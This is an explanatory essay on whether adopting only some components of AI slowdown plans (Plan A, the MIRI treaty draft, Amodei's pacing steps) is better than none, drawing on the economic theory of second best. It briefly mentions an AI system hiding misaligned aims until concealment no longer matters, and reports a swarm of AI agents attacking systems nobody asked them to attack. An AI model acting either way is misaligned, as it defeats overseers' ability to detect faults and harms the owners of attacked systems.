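# Is partially implementing an AI slowdown plan better than implementing none of it?

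## What a full AI slowdown plan contains

An AI slowdown plan is a proposal for governments and companies to hold back the development of more capable AI systems until people know how to build them safely. The detailed plans combine many measures, including limits on training, inspection of data centres, publication of research and penalties for cheating. A full plan has every component in force, a partial plan has only some of them, and the baseline is what would happen with none. Part of a good plan may not be better than none of it, because the designers meant the components to support one another, and a component may do less without the rest, or do harm.

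The question is practical because the planners allow for partial adoption. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project published one plan in July 2026, discussed with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) a list of measures that the United States could adopt one at a time, including chip tracking and whistleblower protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and a staged route to it that begins with transparency and confidence-building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out three steps that need not come strictly in order, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else.

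### How AI systems improve

Developers train a modern AI system rather than write its behaviour line by line. During training, an automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. This uses compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Analysts measure compute in chips, often as equivalents of Nvidia's H100, or in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

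AI progress comes from more compute and from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give more capability for the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

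Running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and the same chips can be used for both training and inference. A limit on training alone lets people keep using the models they already have, so it protects less once a model exists that is dangerous merely to use. Scher and colleagues argue that controls would then have to cover inference as well, as they would if a model could do much of the work of AI research.

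A model of that kind could set off an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The underlying process is called recursive self-improvement. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) divides the path to it into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments, write the code and grade the results with help from AI. In the second, AI does most of this work under human supervision. In the third, AI builds and checks the next model without any human involvement. Parekh places the industry in the second stage. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI doing more of the work of building the next generation. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

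The fear is that this process would lead to superintelligence within months or a few years, before anyone has solved alignment. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and alignment is the problem of giving such a system aims that its makers can trust. Kokotajlo argues that developers need more time largely because failures could be hidden. A capable system with the wrong aims might realise this and hide it until hiding it no longer mattered, so developers could not find the fault by ordinary trial and error. Kokotajlo also expects developers to have to stop several times as systems become more capable, reassess, and perhaps redo whole training runs. Another fear is that the few people who controlled the first superintelligent systems might gain power that nobody else could check.

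### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A in the form of a year-by-year scenario. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario assumes that the American government chooses wisely and that every other government behaves as it plausibly would. The project estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like this will happen.

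The deal starts with chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They then locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and sales records lead to much of the rest. The team estimates that the search would find 98.5% of all chips. Owners move these into licensed data centres, which auditors from the other country may inspect and where monitoring devices record what the chips are doing. Engineers would need one to two years to get the devices ready. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% on the cost of each new data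 centre.

Training of new models stops for a time while governments negotiate lasting rules. It resumes under "total research transparency", which means that companies publish how they train their models and what is going on in their research clusters. As *total research transparency would be nice* explains, this is also how the parties decide what to regulate, since each sees what the others are doing and they negotiate over whatever alarms them. Customers' conversations with AI systems stay private. The plan also includes advice against publishing the weights of the most advanced models, partly because a covert project, meaning a hidden AI programme that breaches the agreement, could use them.

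AI development then continues under a common capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of top human experts and spend years using AI systems at that level to work on alignment. The participating countries use tradable compute allowances to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and a citizens' dividend provides an income for those who have lost their jobs.

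Plan A includes a timetable for resuming AI development because it treats delay as dangerous too. Astral Codex Ten lists several dangers. Arms-control treaties decay, as the New START treaty between the United States and Russia did before it expired in 2026. A government that hid the missing 1.5% of chips might reach an intelligence explosion by itself after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually make dangerous training possible on a university's hardware, where inspectors could not track it. If alignment remains unsolved, however, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

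Kokotajlo condenses all this into four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI broadly and keep progress reversible. In Kokotajlo's account, the third follows from the first two, since others catch up when nobody races ahead and the methods are public. The fourth is needed because, under the other three alone, if the deal collapsed after years of construction, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute. The plan therefore provides for destroying data centres built after the deal.

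### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft in November 2025. They want a halt that could last decades, because they think nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

The agreement's main limit is on the size of training runs. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires neither for smaller runs. Some existing models exceeded the upper threshold: DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. The thresholds are cautious because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they are open to negotiation.

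Member states locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor what owners do with them. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside a monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors have continuous physical access at first. Under the plan, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later reduce the need for inspections.

Plan A, from Kokotajlo's team, would have companies publish their methods, but the MIRI authors' agreement would forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification. They reason that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer will then need no approval. They believe governments could police such a ban because few people, probably thousands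 or tens of thousands, have the relevant skills. The checks include interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted mid-sized runs use only approved methods, since a novel method would be evidence of forbidden research.

An executive council governs the agreement, initially made up of the United States and China, and may admit other powers. Countries in the agreement deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to those outside it. If a country or group works towards superintelligence anyway, they start with diplomacy and sanctions and may go on to disrupt the project by other means. The conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a years-long record of success in AI alignment, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. The plan's acknowledged drawbacks are lost benefits from AI, the end of the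 American technological lead, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some new openings for authoritarian abuse.

### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei prefers the word "pacing", which means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei's two reasons for proposing this in September 2026 are that AI is accelerating AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

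In the first of the three steps, each leading company admits embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic countries coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent that compliance can be verified. Amodei would keep American export controls on China throughout.

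Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned part of this programme into five principles for legislation at the end of November. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them as follows:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties test the models, with power to block both public release and internal training.
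- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- A waiting period delays the use of a significantly more capable model for improving the next one.
- Capability thresholds stop the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. Amodei compared it to a control rod in a reactor, as quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained in October set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

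### Seven components

The three plans differ in ambition. The MIRI plan calls for decades, the plan from Kokotajlo's team calls for about one decade, and Amodei writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But their measures fall under the same seven headings.

| Component | AI Futures Project | Scher and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published research, declared chips | Declared chips; some research forbidden | Risk assessments, disclosure of incidents |
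| Limits | Training halt, then a shared capability ceiling | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research bans | Waiting period, capability thresholds |
| Verification | Audits and monitoring devices in data centres | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews | Embedded evaluators, outside testing |
| Enforcement | Chips only for licensed customers | Sanctions, then disruption | Power to block training and release |
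| Wide participation | US and China, later other countries | US and China, then as many states as possible | Democracies, then talks with China |
| Reversibility | Destruction of data centres built after the deal | No separate provision | No separate step or principle |
| Protections against abuse of power | Public knowledge of the values in AI systems, broad access | Multilateral control, narrow authority | No separate step or principle |

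Transparency means letting people outside an AI project see its research, models or practices. It allows more researchers to look for safety problems and lets outsiders notice a reckless developer. It works only if those outsiders can understand what they see and someone can pressure the developer or enforce rules. Publishing methods also helps competitors, though Plan A sets a common ceiling on what they may build with those methods.

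Limits provide the extra time in a slowdown plan, but they depend on the rest of the plan more than any other component does. A party that keeps to a limit wants assurance that its rivals do the same, which requires verification, and wants violators punished, which requires enforcement. A limit on compute alone also still allows algorithmic progress, which is why the MIRI plan restricts research as well.

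Verification means checking whether a party keeps a stated limit. It makes a deal possible between governments that distrust each other. It requires a limit precise enough to check. It also requires a minimum of transparency, because inspectors cannot examine chips they cannot locate. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary chip registration because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

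A full plan includes enforcement because inspection can expose a covert breach but cannot stop a government that breaks the rules openly. Enforcement means penalizing the violator or physically stopping the project. It depends on verification to identify who is behind a hidden breach, and on a coalition strong enough to act when the violator is a large country.

A slowdown agreement needs wide participation so that countries outside it don't overtake those inside. To give countries a reason to join, Plan A offers them data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the resulting wealth, while MIRI's proposal adds the threat of sanctions. Participation also depends on verification, since few governments would join without a way to check that others comply.

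Reversibility is the ability to return to roughly the starting position if a deal fails. It matters most in a plan that permits growth while the agreement lasts. It depends on verification, because the parties must know where the new data centres are, and on credible enforcement, because each party must believe that the other's new data centres will be destroyed.

The last component is a set of safeguards against dangers that the plan itself may create. Governments that track researchers and bring AI infrastructure under their supervision could misuse both powers. Scher and colleagues mention multilateral control and narrowly defined authority. Kokotajlo puts more weight on openness, arguing that if a company commands an army of AI systems, the public should know exactly what values its engineers have put into them. These safeguards require transparency about the overseers as well as the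 developers, and institutions independent enough to restrain them.

### What was in force in early December 2026

The binding rules in the United States came mainly from the states and concerned transparency. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the choices the state faces in implementing it. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), California and New York law already required leading developers to test their models and to publish a summary of the results, a safety framework, and a report on each frontier model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic proposed that federal law add evaluation by independent outsiders and regular reports on a developer's overall risk.

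On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for controls and audits in four layers, with roles for outside evaluators and independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

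Anthropic had gone further on its own. Embedded evaluators had begun work there by the end of November. On 30 November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models on the same day. Parekh adds that the pause lasts until the company's safeguards against misuse improve, and that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

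The statutory waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the federal power to block training, the FLOP thresholds and the US-China deal were all still proposals. Amodei was asking Congress for a federal law that would set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas. Lotz reported at the time that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

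## The theory of second best

American rules at the end of 2026 covered a few components of a slowdown plan and left out most of the rest. Economists have studied similarly incomplete arrangements in markets since the 1950s. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that a government that cannot make a whole economy efficient should not necessarily make as much of it efficient as possible, contrary to what many had assumed.

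The idea grew out of research on customs unions, groups of countries that drop tariffs on one another's goods and keep them on everyone else's. Such a union can leave its members poorer, even though it looks like a step towards free trade, if they switch from the cheapest producer to a partner whose goods are now exempt from the tariff. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalled noticing that economists kept finding the same result in separate contexts without seeing how general it was. Lancaster produced a proof the same afternoon. Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had already made the underlying observation.

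### The theorem

An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. This requires that, for every pair of goods, the rate at which consumers would willingly swap one for the other equals the rate at which the economy can switch from producing one to producing the other. *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) describes a case where this condition fails. Apples sell for $3 a pound, which is what an extra pound costs to produce, while a monopoly charges $3 for a coconut that costs $1.50 to produce. Shoppers therefore treat a coconut and a pound of apples as equally valuable, but the economy could produce two coconuts in place of that pound of apples, so it is producing too few coconuts.

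Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if a constraint prevents one of these conditions from holding, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". Economists call the best arrangement attainable under the constraint the second best. The name is a little misleading because, as Wiens points out, this arrangement might rank 47th among all possible outcomes. It follows from the theorem that reformers can't tell which of two imperfect situations is better by counting the conditions that hold in each.

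The proof is an exercise in constrained optimisation, which Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, restates in general terms. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the quantities of n goods. The function F(x₁, …, xₙ) is the thing to maximise, in this case social welfare, and the equation G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 expresses the limit on what the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Gᵢ for the extra productive capacity that it uses up. The standard method is to form the function

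L = F − λG

and set its derivative with respect to each quantity to zero. The number λ measures how much welfare a little more capacity would add. The result is Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every good, and dividing by the same equation for good n removes λ:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

On the left is the rate at which consumers would swap good i for good n, and on the right the rate at which the economy can convert one into the other, so this is the efficiency condition again. Now suppose that something keeps goods 1 and n out of line:

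F₁ / Fₙ = k · G₁ / Gₙ, with k different from 1

If good 1 is coconuts and good n is apples, the monopoly makes k equal to 2. Whoever is looking for the best arrangement must now respect this constraint as well as the production limit, so the function gains a third term:

L′ = F − βG − μ(F₁ / Fₙ − k · G₁ / Gₙ)

Here β does the work that λ did before, and μ measures how much the new constraint costs at the margin. Setting the derivatives to zero gives Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ, where Hᵢ is the derivative of the bracketed expression with respect to xᵢ. For goods i and n, the condition becomes

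Fᵢ / Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ)

The condition for good i has changed even though nothing has interfered with that good. The old condition returns only if μ is zero, meaning that the constraint does not reduce welfare, or if Hᵢ/Hₙ happens to equal Gᵢ/Gₙ. Hᵢ contains the cross-effects, which are the changes an extra unit of good i makes to the value or production cost of goods 1 and n. If people eat bananas with coconuts, cheap bananas lead them to buy more coconuts, which the monopoly has made too scarce. Selling bananas below cost can then raise welfare, even though it breaks a condition that could have been met.

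Lipsey summarises an example from the 1956 article in which the best tariff depends on these cross-effects. A small country makes good X and imports Y and Z, and it cannot remove its tariff on Z. If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on it lies between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with Z, the government should subsidise Y. Abolishing the tariff on Y, the step that looks most like free trade, is not the best policy in any of these cases.

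### A polluting monopoly

A reform can do harm even in a single market. James Buchanan made this point about pollution taxes in 1969. In a simple example, a monopoly can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q each. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 30 worth of harm to outsiders. Buyers value the Q units at 100Q − Q²/2 in total. Subtracting the production cost and the harm leaves welfare of 50Q − Q²/2, which is highest when Q is 50.

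The market has two faults, which push output in opposite directions. The firm ignores the harm to outsiders, which leads it to produce more, and it holds back sales to keep the price up, which leads it to produce less. A pollution tax of 30 a unit would correct the first fault by making the firm pay for the harm, and competition would correct the second by driving the price down to cost. A monopolist expands until the revenue from one more unit, 100 − 2Q, falls to the cost of making it, while competing firms expand until the price falls to that cost.

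| Reform | Output rule | Output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 − 2Q = 20 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Pollution tax only | 100 − 2Q = 50 | 25 | 75 | 937.5 |
| Competition only | 100 − Q = 20 | 80 | 20 | 800 |
| Both | 100 − Q = 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |

Adopting either reform alone gives a worse outcome than adopting neither. The monopolist's output of 40 is already below the ideal of 50, and the tax cuts it further. Introducing competition without the tax removes the only restraint on a polluting industry, and pollution doubles.

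The same two measures are complements: each is worth more when the other is in place. The tax lowers welfare by 262.5 when the firm is a monopoly but raises it by 450 when the market is competitive. Competition lowers welfare by 400 without the tax but raises it by 312.5 with it. Completing both reforms gains only 50 over doing nothing, while stopping after one loses at least five times as much. *Market Structure and Externalities*, a textbook section that uses a paper mill as its example, similarly finds that a tax making firms bear the full cost of pollution produces the social optimum in a competitive market but not in a non-competitive one.

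### What the theorem does not show

Whether either reform helps on its own depends on the harm per unit, if the rest of the example stays the same. If the harm is below 20, competition alone is better than no reform, because the monopoly's restriction of output is then the more serious fault. If the harm is above about 53, the tax alone is better than no reform. At a harm of 60, for example, the tax raises welfare from zero to 150, out of a possible 200. Each reform backfires only when the harm is between 20 and about 53. The theorem therefore shows that a partial reform won't necessarily help just because the complete one would, but it gives no reason to think that partial reform usually does damage.

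The strength of a measure matters as well as the choice of measure. Suppose that a government splits the monopoly into two firms, each of which sets its output taking the other's as given, and leaves pollution untaxed. Output rises to about 53 and welfare rises from 1,200 to 1,244, whereas full competition would have reduced welfare to 800. A partial tax can also do better than a full one when the harm is larger. At a harm of 50 a unit, taxing the monopolist the full 50 reduces welfare from 400 to 337.5, but a tax of 20 raises it to 450. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* derives a general formula for how much of the harm such a tax should cover. At the original harm of 30, however, even a small tax reduces welfare, and the government's best policy with the monopoly in place is to subsidise its output by 20 a unit.

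Lipsey and Lancaster contributed to the misunderstanding by writing, in their informal summary, that the economy reaches the second best "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". As Wiens notes, they had proved only that the remaining conditions do not necessarily hold at the second best. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, find philosophers repeating the stronger claim when they cite the theorem.

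Some economists draw the opposite conclusion and dismiss the theory as empty. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory: Filling Imaginary Economic Boxes* argues that the theory suits blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of real public issues. Lipsey partly agrees. He accepts that nobody can calculate the second best for a whole economy, because real economies contain monopolies, spillovers, missing markets and unequal information all at once, and because innovation makes the future uncertain in ways nobody can assign odds to.

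But most policy questions are narrower. A government may want to know the cheapest way to cut emissions by a given amount, or whether a bridge is worth its cost. An analyst can often answer such questions by working out the main effects and roughly allowing for the rest. Cost-benefit analysts routinely do this when they replace a distorted market price with an estimate of what a resource is really worth. Lipsey calls such advice an art because it combines theory and evidence with judgement about the particular case.

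### When piecemeal reform is safe

Economists have looked for conditions under which a government can improve one part of an economy without studying all the others. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston proposed separability in 1965. Roughly, a problem is separable when its parts do not affect one another. In the equations above, suppose that each good's value and production cost depend only on its own quantity. The cross-effects then disappear, so Hᵢ is zero for every good other than 1 and n, and the conditions that link those other goods to one another still hold.

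How much this helps depends on how many links remain. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, models an economy with three goods that consumers value equally and independently of one another, but that draw on the same pool of resources. If one good carries a 100% tax that the government cannot remove, the best tax on a second good is 26%, and abolishing any tax of up to 61% on the second good makes people worse off. This is because taxing the second good frees resources, some of which go into making more of the first good, which the original tax had made too scarce. In the 2007 retrospect, Lipsey accepts that second-best problems vanish between completely unconnected parts of an economy, but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases.

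In 1970, Edward Foster and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that, under certain assumptions about production and demand, welfare rises when a government reduces every distortion by the same proportion. The polluting monopoly illustrates why reducing distortions together can be safer. Suppose the government halves both faults by splitting the firm in two and charging a tax of 15, half the harm. Output is then about 43 and welfare 1,228. If the government continues to reduce both faults in step, welfare climbs steadily to 1,250, without the dip that either full reform causes alone. Splitting the firm in two is a natural way to halve monopoly power in this example, but Lipsey doubts that anyone could define an equal cut across taxes, market power and missing information in a real economy.

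Under Tatsuo Hatta's 1977 rule, which requires less coordination, a government first reduces the largest distortion to the level of the next largest. Hatta proved that this raises welfare if the affected good is a substitute for all the others. Without that condition, it can reduce welfare. In the tariff example, suppose the tariff on Y is slightly higher than the one on Z. Lowering it towards the tariff on Z raises welfare if Y is a substitute for the home-produced good, X. If people use Y and X together, the same step reduces welfare, because the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z.

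Another argument for small steps is that introducing a slight distortion into an undistorted market does almost no harm at first, while easing a serious distortion elsewhere brings an immediate gain, so a small corrective policy should be better than none. Lipsey replies that this requires a market with no distortion, and such markets are hard to find. Lipsey also objects to all rules of this kind because their proofs usually consider only one kind of distortion, often taxes, and ignore effects on innovation. A large firm with high prices may look worse than two smaller ones but still do more good over time if it spends its profits on research.

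These results are more useful as a guide to what to investigate than as rules to apply directly. The questions to investigate are whether the parts interact, whether a reformer can change them together, and whether one fault is much larger than the rest and was not offsetting another.

### Acting on poor information

Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that ignorance can justify following first-best rules, the rules that would be right if there were no distortions elsewhere. In the situation Ng called third best, a distortion cannot be removed, and the policymaker does not know in which direction it has shifted the best setting of a policy that can still be adjusted. The argument assumes that each further step away from the best setting does more harm than the last.

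Suppose the best setting is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the first-best rule, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. Keeping to the rule gives a loss of 1 either way. Aiming at one of the two settings gives a loss of 0 if the guess is right and 4 if it is wrong, an average of 2. So a policymaker who doesn't know which direction to move should stay at the first-best rule, and one who knows the direction but not the distance should move a little that way.

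Ng's argument has had practical influence. Lipsey cites a 2008 report in which the Australian government's Productivity Commission argued that pursuing the first best while ignoring distortions elsewhere would be "close to the mark". Lipsey's main objection is that Ng started from an economy at its optimum and then introduced one distortion, whereas real policymakers start with many. If they do not know whether the best setting is above or below the present one, then by the same reasoning they should leave it alone, so Ng's argument supports whatever policy is already in place.

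Ng's and Lipsey's conclusions both follow from their assumptions, which differ on where the policymaker's uncertainty is centred. When losses grow with the square of the error, the best choice is the average of the settings the policymaker thinks might be right. Ng places that average at the first-best rule, and Lipsey places it at current practice. Evidence about how the parts of the economy interact may move the average somewhere else, so someone who has it need not accept either conclusion.

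Lipsey also questions the assumption about rising losses. It may hold near the optimum, but it cannot hold everywhere, because then a high enough tax on peanuts would reduce a whole community's welfare to nothing. The damage actually levels off once people stop buying peanuts. So a gamble on a large change can have a better expected result than caution when policy is far from the optimum.

### The fallacy of approximation

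Political philosophers took up the theorem because they face a similar problem. They describe an ideally just society and then ask what to do in a world that will not reach it. The achievable society that most resembles the ideal may not be the best achievable one. In Amartya Sen's example, a drinker prefers red wine to white but likes a mixture of the two least, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

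In an example Robert Goodin gave in 1995, someone's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If none is for sale, the buyer may reasonably prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford matches the ideal in two respects out of three and the Mercedes matches it in none. In *The Bioethics of Second Best* (2012), Goodin added that policies interact. Education helps people stay healthy and find work, and good health helps them keep their jobs, so governments should judge education, health and employment policies together.

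In *Utopophobia* (2020), David Estlund generalizes the point beyond economics. He identifies an assumption behind this reasoning, called Superset: if a set of conditions is valuable as a whole, then adding another of the conditions to any part of the set makes that part more valuable. The fallacy of approximation is to rely on this assumption without checking it. In an example that Hammerton and Patra adapt from Estlund, pill A controls a dangerous heart condition and pill B relieves pill A's debilitating side effects. A patient who can get only one of the pills may be better off taking neither. By contrast, a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes are each worth having alone.

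The pill example shows why the fallacy is broader than the theorem. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof assumes quantities that vary smoothly, and the colour of a car does not. It also assumes a constraint on the balance between two things, such as the fixed ratio k in the equations above, which Wiens distinguishes from a cap on the level of one thing. If a cap on x₁ replaces the bracketed term in L′, the new term's derivative with respect to every other quantity is zero. The conditions that link the other quantities then still hold, though the best levels of those quantities may change. A component left out of a slowdown plan resembles a level held at zero, so the theorem gives no special reason to change the balance among the remaining components. The danger comes from interactions like the one between the pills, where the best amount of the remaining remedy may also be zero.

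Wiens argues that the theorem nonetheless extends to political ideals, if an ideal society is understood as the best attainable balance of several values. In Wiens's example, a society's worth is the product of its equality, freedom and security (e × f × s), subject to the limit f + e²s² = 1. If something forces the ratio of freedom to security to twice what the ideal rule prescribes, the best society that remains also breaks the ideal rule for freedom and equality. This example proves less than it seems to, because equality and security enter both formulas only as a product. The two ideal rules are therefore the same equation, f = 2e²s², and breaking one necessarily breaks the other. The general theorem does not depend on the example, but whether real political values meet its conditions is still debatable.

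In the earlier article, Wiens also points out that philosophers often misapply the theorem to cases where the world differs from the assumptions behind an ideal, for instance when people lack the sense of justice that John Rawls assumed in deriving principles for a just society. The theorem applies when the principles themselves are not satisfied. Unfavourable circumstances may make them harder to satisfy, but showing this requires a separate argument. When a principle does go unsatisfied, Wiens thinks the theorem's warning is serious, because steady progress towards the ideal won't necessarily bring steady improvement.

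Schwarz's *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* defends approximating an ideal under limited conditions. If the description of the ideal lists only things that are good in themselves, each adds to the total independently, and more of each is always better, then the best attainable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. Goodin had conceded that problems of second best arise mainly when people describe an ideal by its institutions rather than by the values those institutions serve. Inspections, training limits and published research are institutions, so implementing most of a slowdown plan is only weak evidence of coming close to its goals.

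Hammerton and Patra go further in defending reasoning by resemblance. People usually reason this way because they do not know exactly how an option's features determine its value, and resemblance can then be reasonable evidence, though not proof. It is most reliable when each feature adds value by itself and does not interfere with the others, as with airbags and anti-lock brakes in a car.

Partly implementing a plan can be worse than not implementing it at all, even when there is only one feature to consider, if the benefit depends on reaching a threshold. In Hammerton and Patra's example, an adviser recommends paying an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will add to it, but the saver has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, the saver's best choice is to pay in $900. If it instead makes a single payment of $1,000 to those who contribute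 at least that much, the saver gets nothing from the government for paying in $900 and would do better to keep the money.

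## Comparing a partial plan with no plan

Let A and B be two components of a slowdown plan, such as a limit on training (A) and inspections to check whether developers keep to it (B). Deciding whether to adopt one without the other means comparing four situations: governments adopt neither, A alone, B alone or both. The value of each situation, V, is the percentage chance that the future goes well, minus an allowance for the measures' downsides. V is an average over the ways events might turn out, so a measure can be worth adopting and still end badly.

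### Complements, thresholds and backfire

People who doubt that A is worth adopting without B may be making any of three claims:

- **Complements:** A is worth less without B. In symbols, V(A) − V(neither) is smaller than V(both) − V(B).
- **Threshold:** A is worth nothing without B, so V(A) = V(neither).
- **Backfire:** A without B is worse than doing nothing, so V(A) < V(neither).

Only backfire makes a partial plan worse than none. Some invented values show how the claims come apart:

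| Case | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Gain from A without B | Gain from A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements only | 20 | 30 | 25 | 50 | +10 | +25 |
| Threshold | 20 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 0 | +25 |
| Backfire | 20 | 12 | 25 | 50 | −8 | +25 |
| A harmful either way | 20 | 12 | 25 | 17 | −8 | −8 |

A and B are complements in the first three rows, but adopting A alone helps in one of them, changes nothing in another and does harm in only one. In the last row, A does harm even though the two are not complements, because it is a bad measure and the plan would be better without it.

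A training limit without inspections could fit any of the first three rows. If most developers keep to it, it slows them down somewhat. If nobody keeps to it, nothing changes. If only careful developers keep to it, reckless ones may take the lead, and the outcome may be worse than with no limit. So an argument that governments cannot enforce a limit without inspections shows only that the limit may achieve little. Anyone who says it would backfire also has to explain what would make things worse than the baseline.

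A partial plan could be worse than no plan if it uses up money or goodwill on measures that achieve nothing by themselves. If the only loss is the inspectors' salaries, though, the harm is trivial compared with the risks the plan addresses. Serious harm would require a larger effect, such as a change in who leads the AI race.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that the plan Google published in April 2025 for its own AI systems depends on, and argues that the whole plan fails if any of them does. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held. The essay recommends plans with alternative routes to success, so that a plan can still succeed after one failure.

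Seven components, each either included or left out, allow 126 possible partial plans, and more if the components can vary in strength. One of Plan A's authors has published estimates directly relevant to comparing a partial plan with no plan, but they cover only three situations.

### One author's estimates

The author estimated the chance of a "great future" as follows:

| Situation | Chance of a great future |
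|---|---|
| Plan A, carried out well for ten years | 95% |
| A crude ten-year slowdown | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The crude version caps compute harshly and does not exempt safety research, because the regulators cannot distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable. "No slowdown" corresponds to Plan D in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Under Plan D, institutions give safety little support, and a small team inside an AI company works on the risks with limited compute.

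On these figures, a crude slowdown is much better than none. It raises the chance of a great future from 20% to 50%, and managing the slowdown well raises it to 95%. To tell whether slowing down and good management are complements, we would also need to know the chance with good management but no slowdown. They are complements if that chance is below 65%, because good management would then add less without a slowdown than the 45 percentage points it adds with one. The chance probably is below 65%, because a race leaves managers little time to act.

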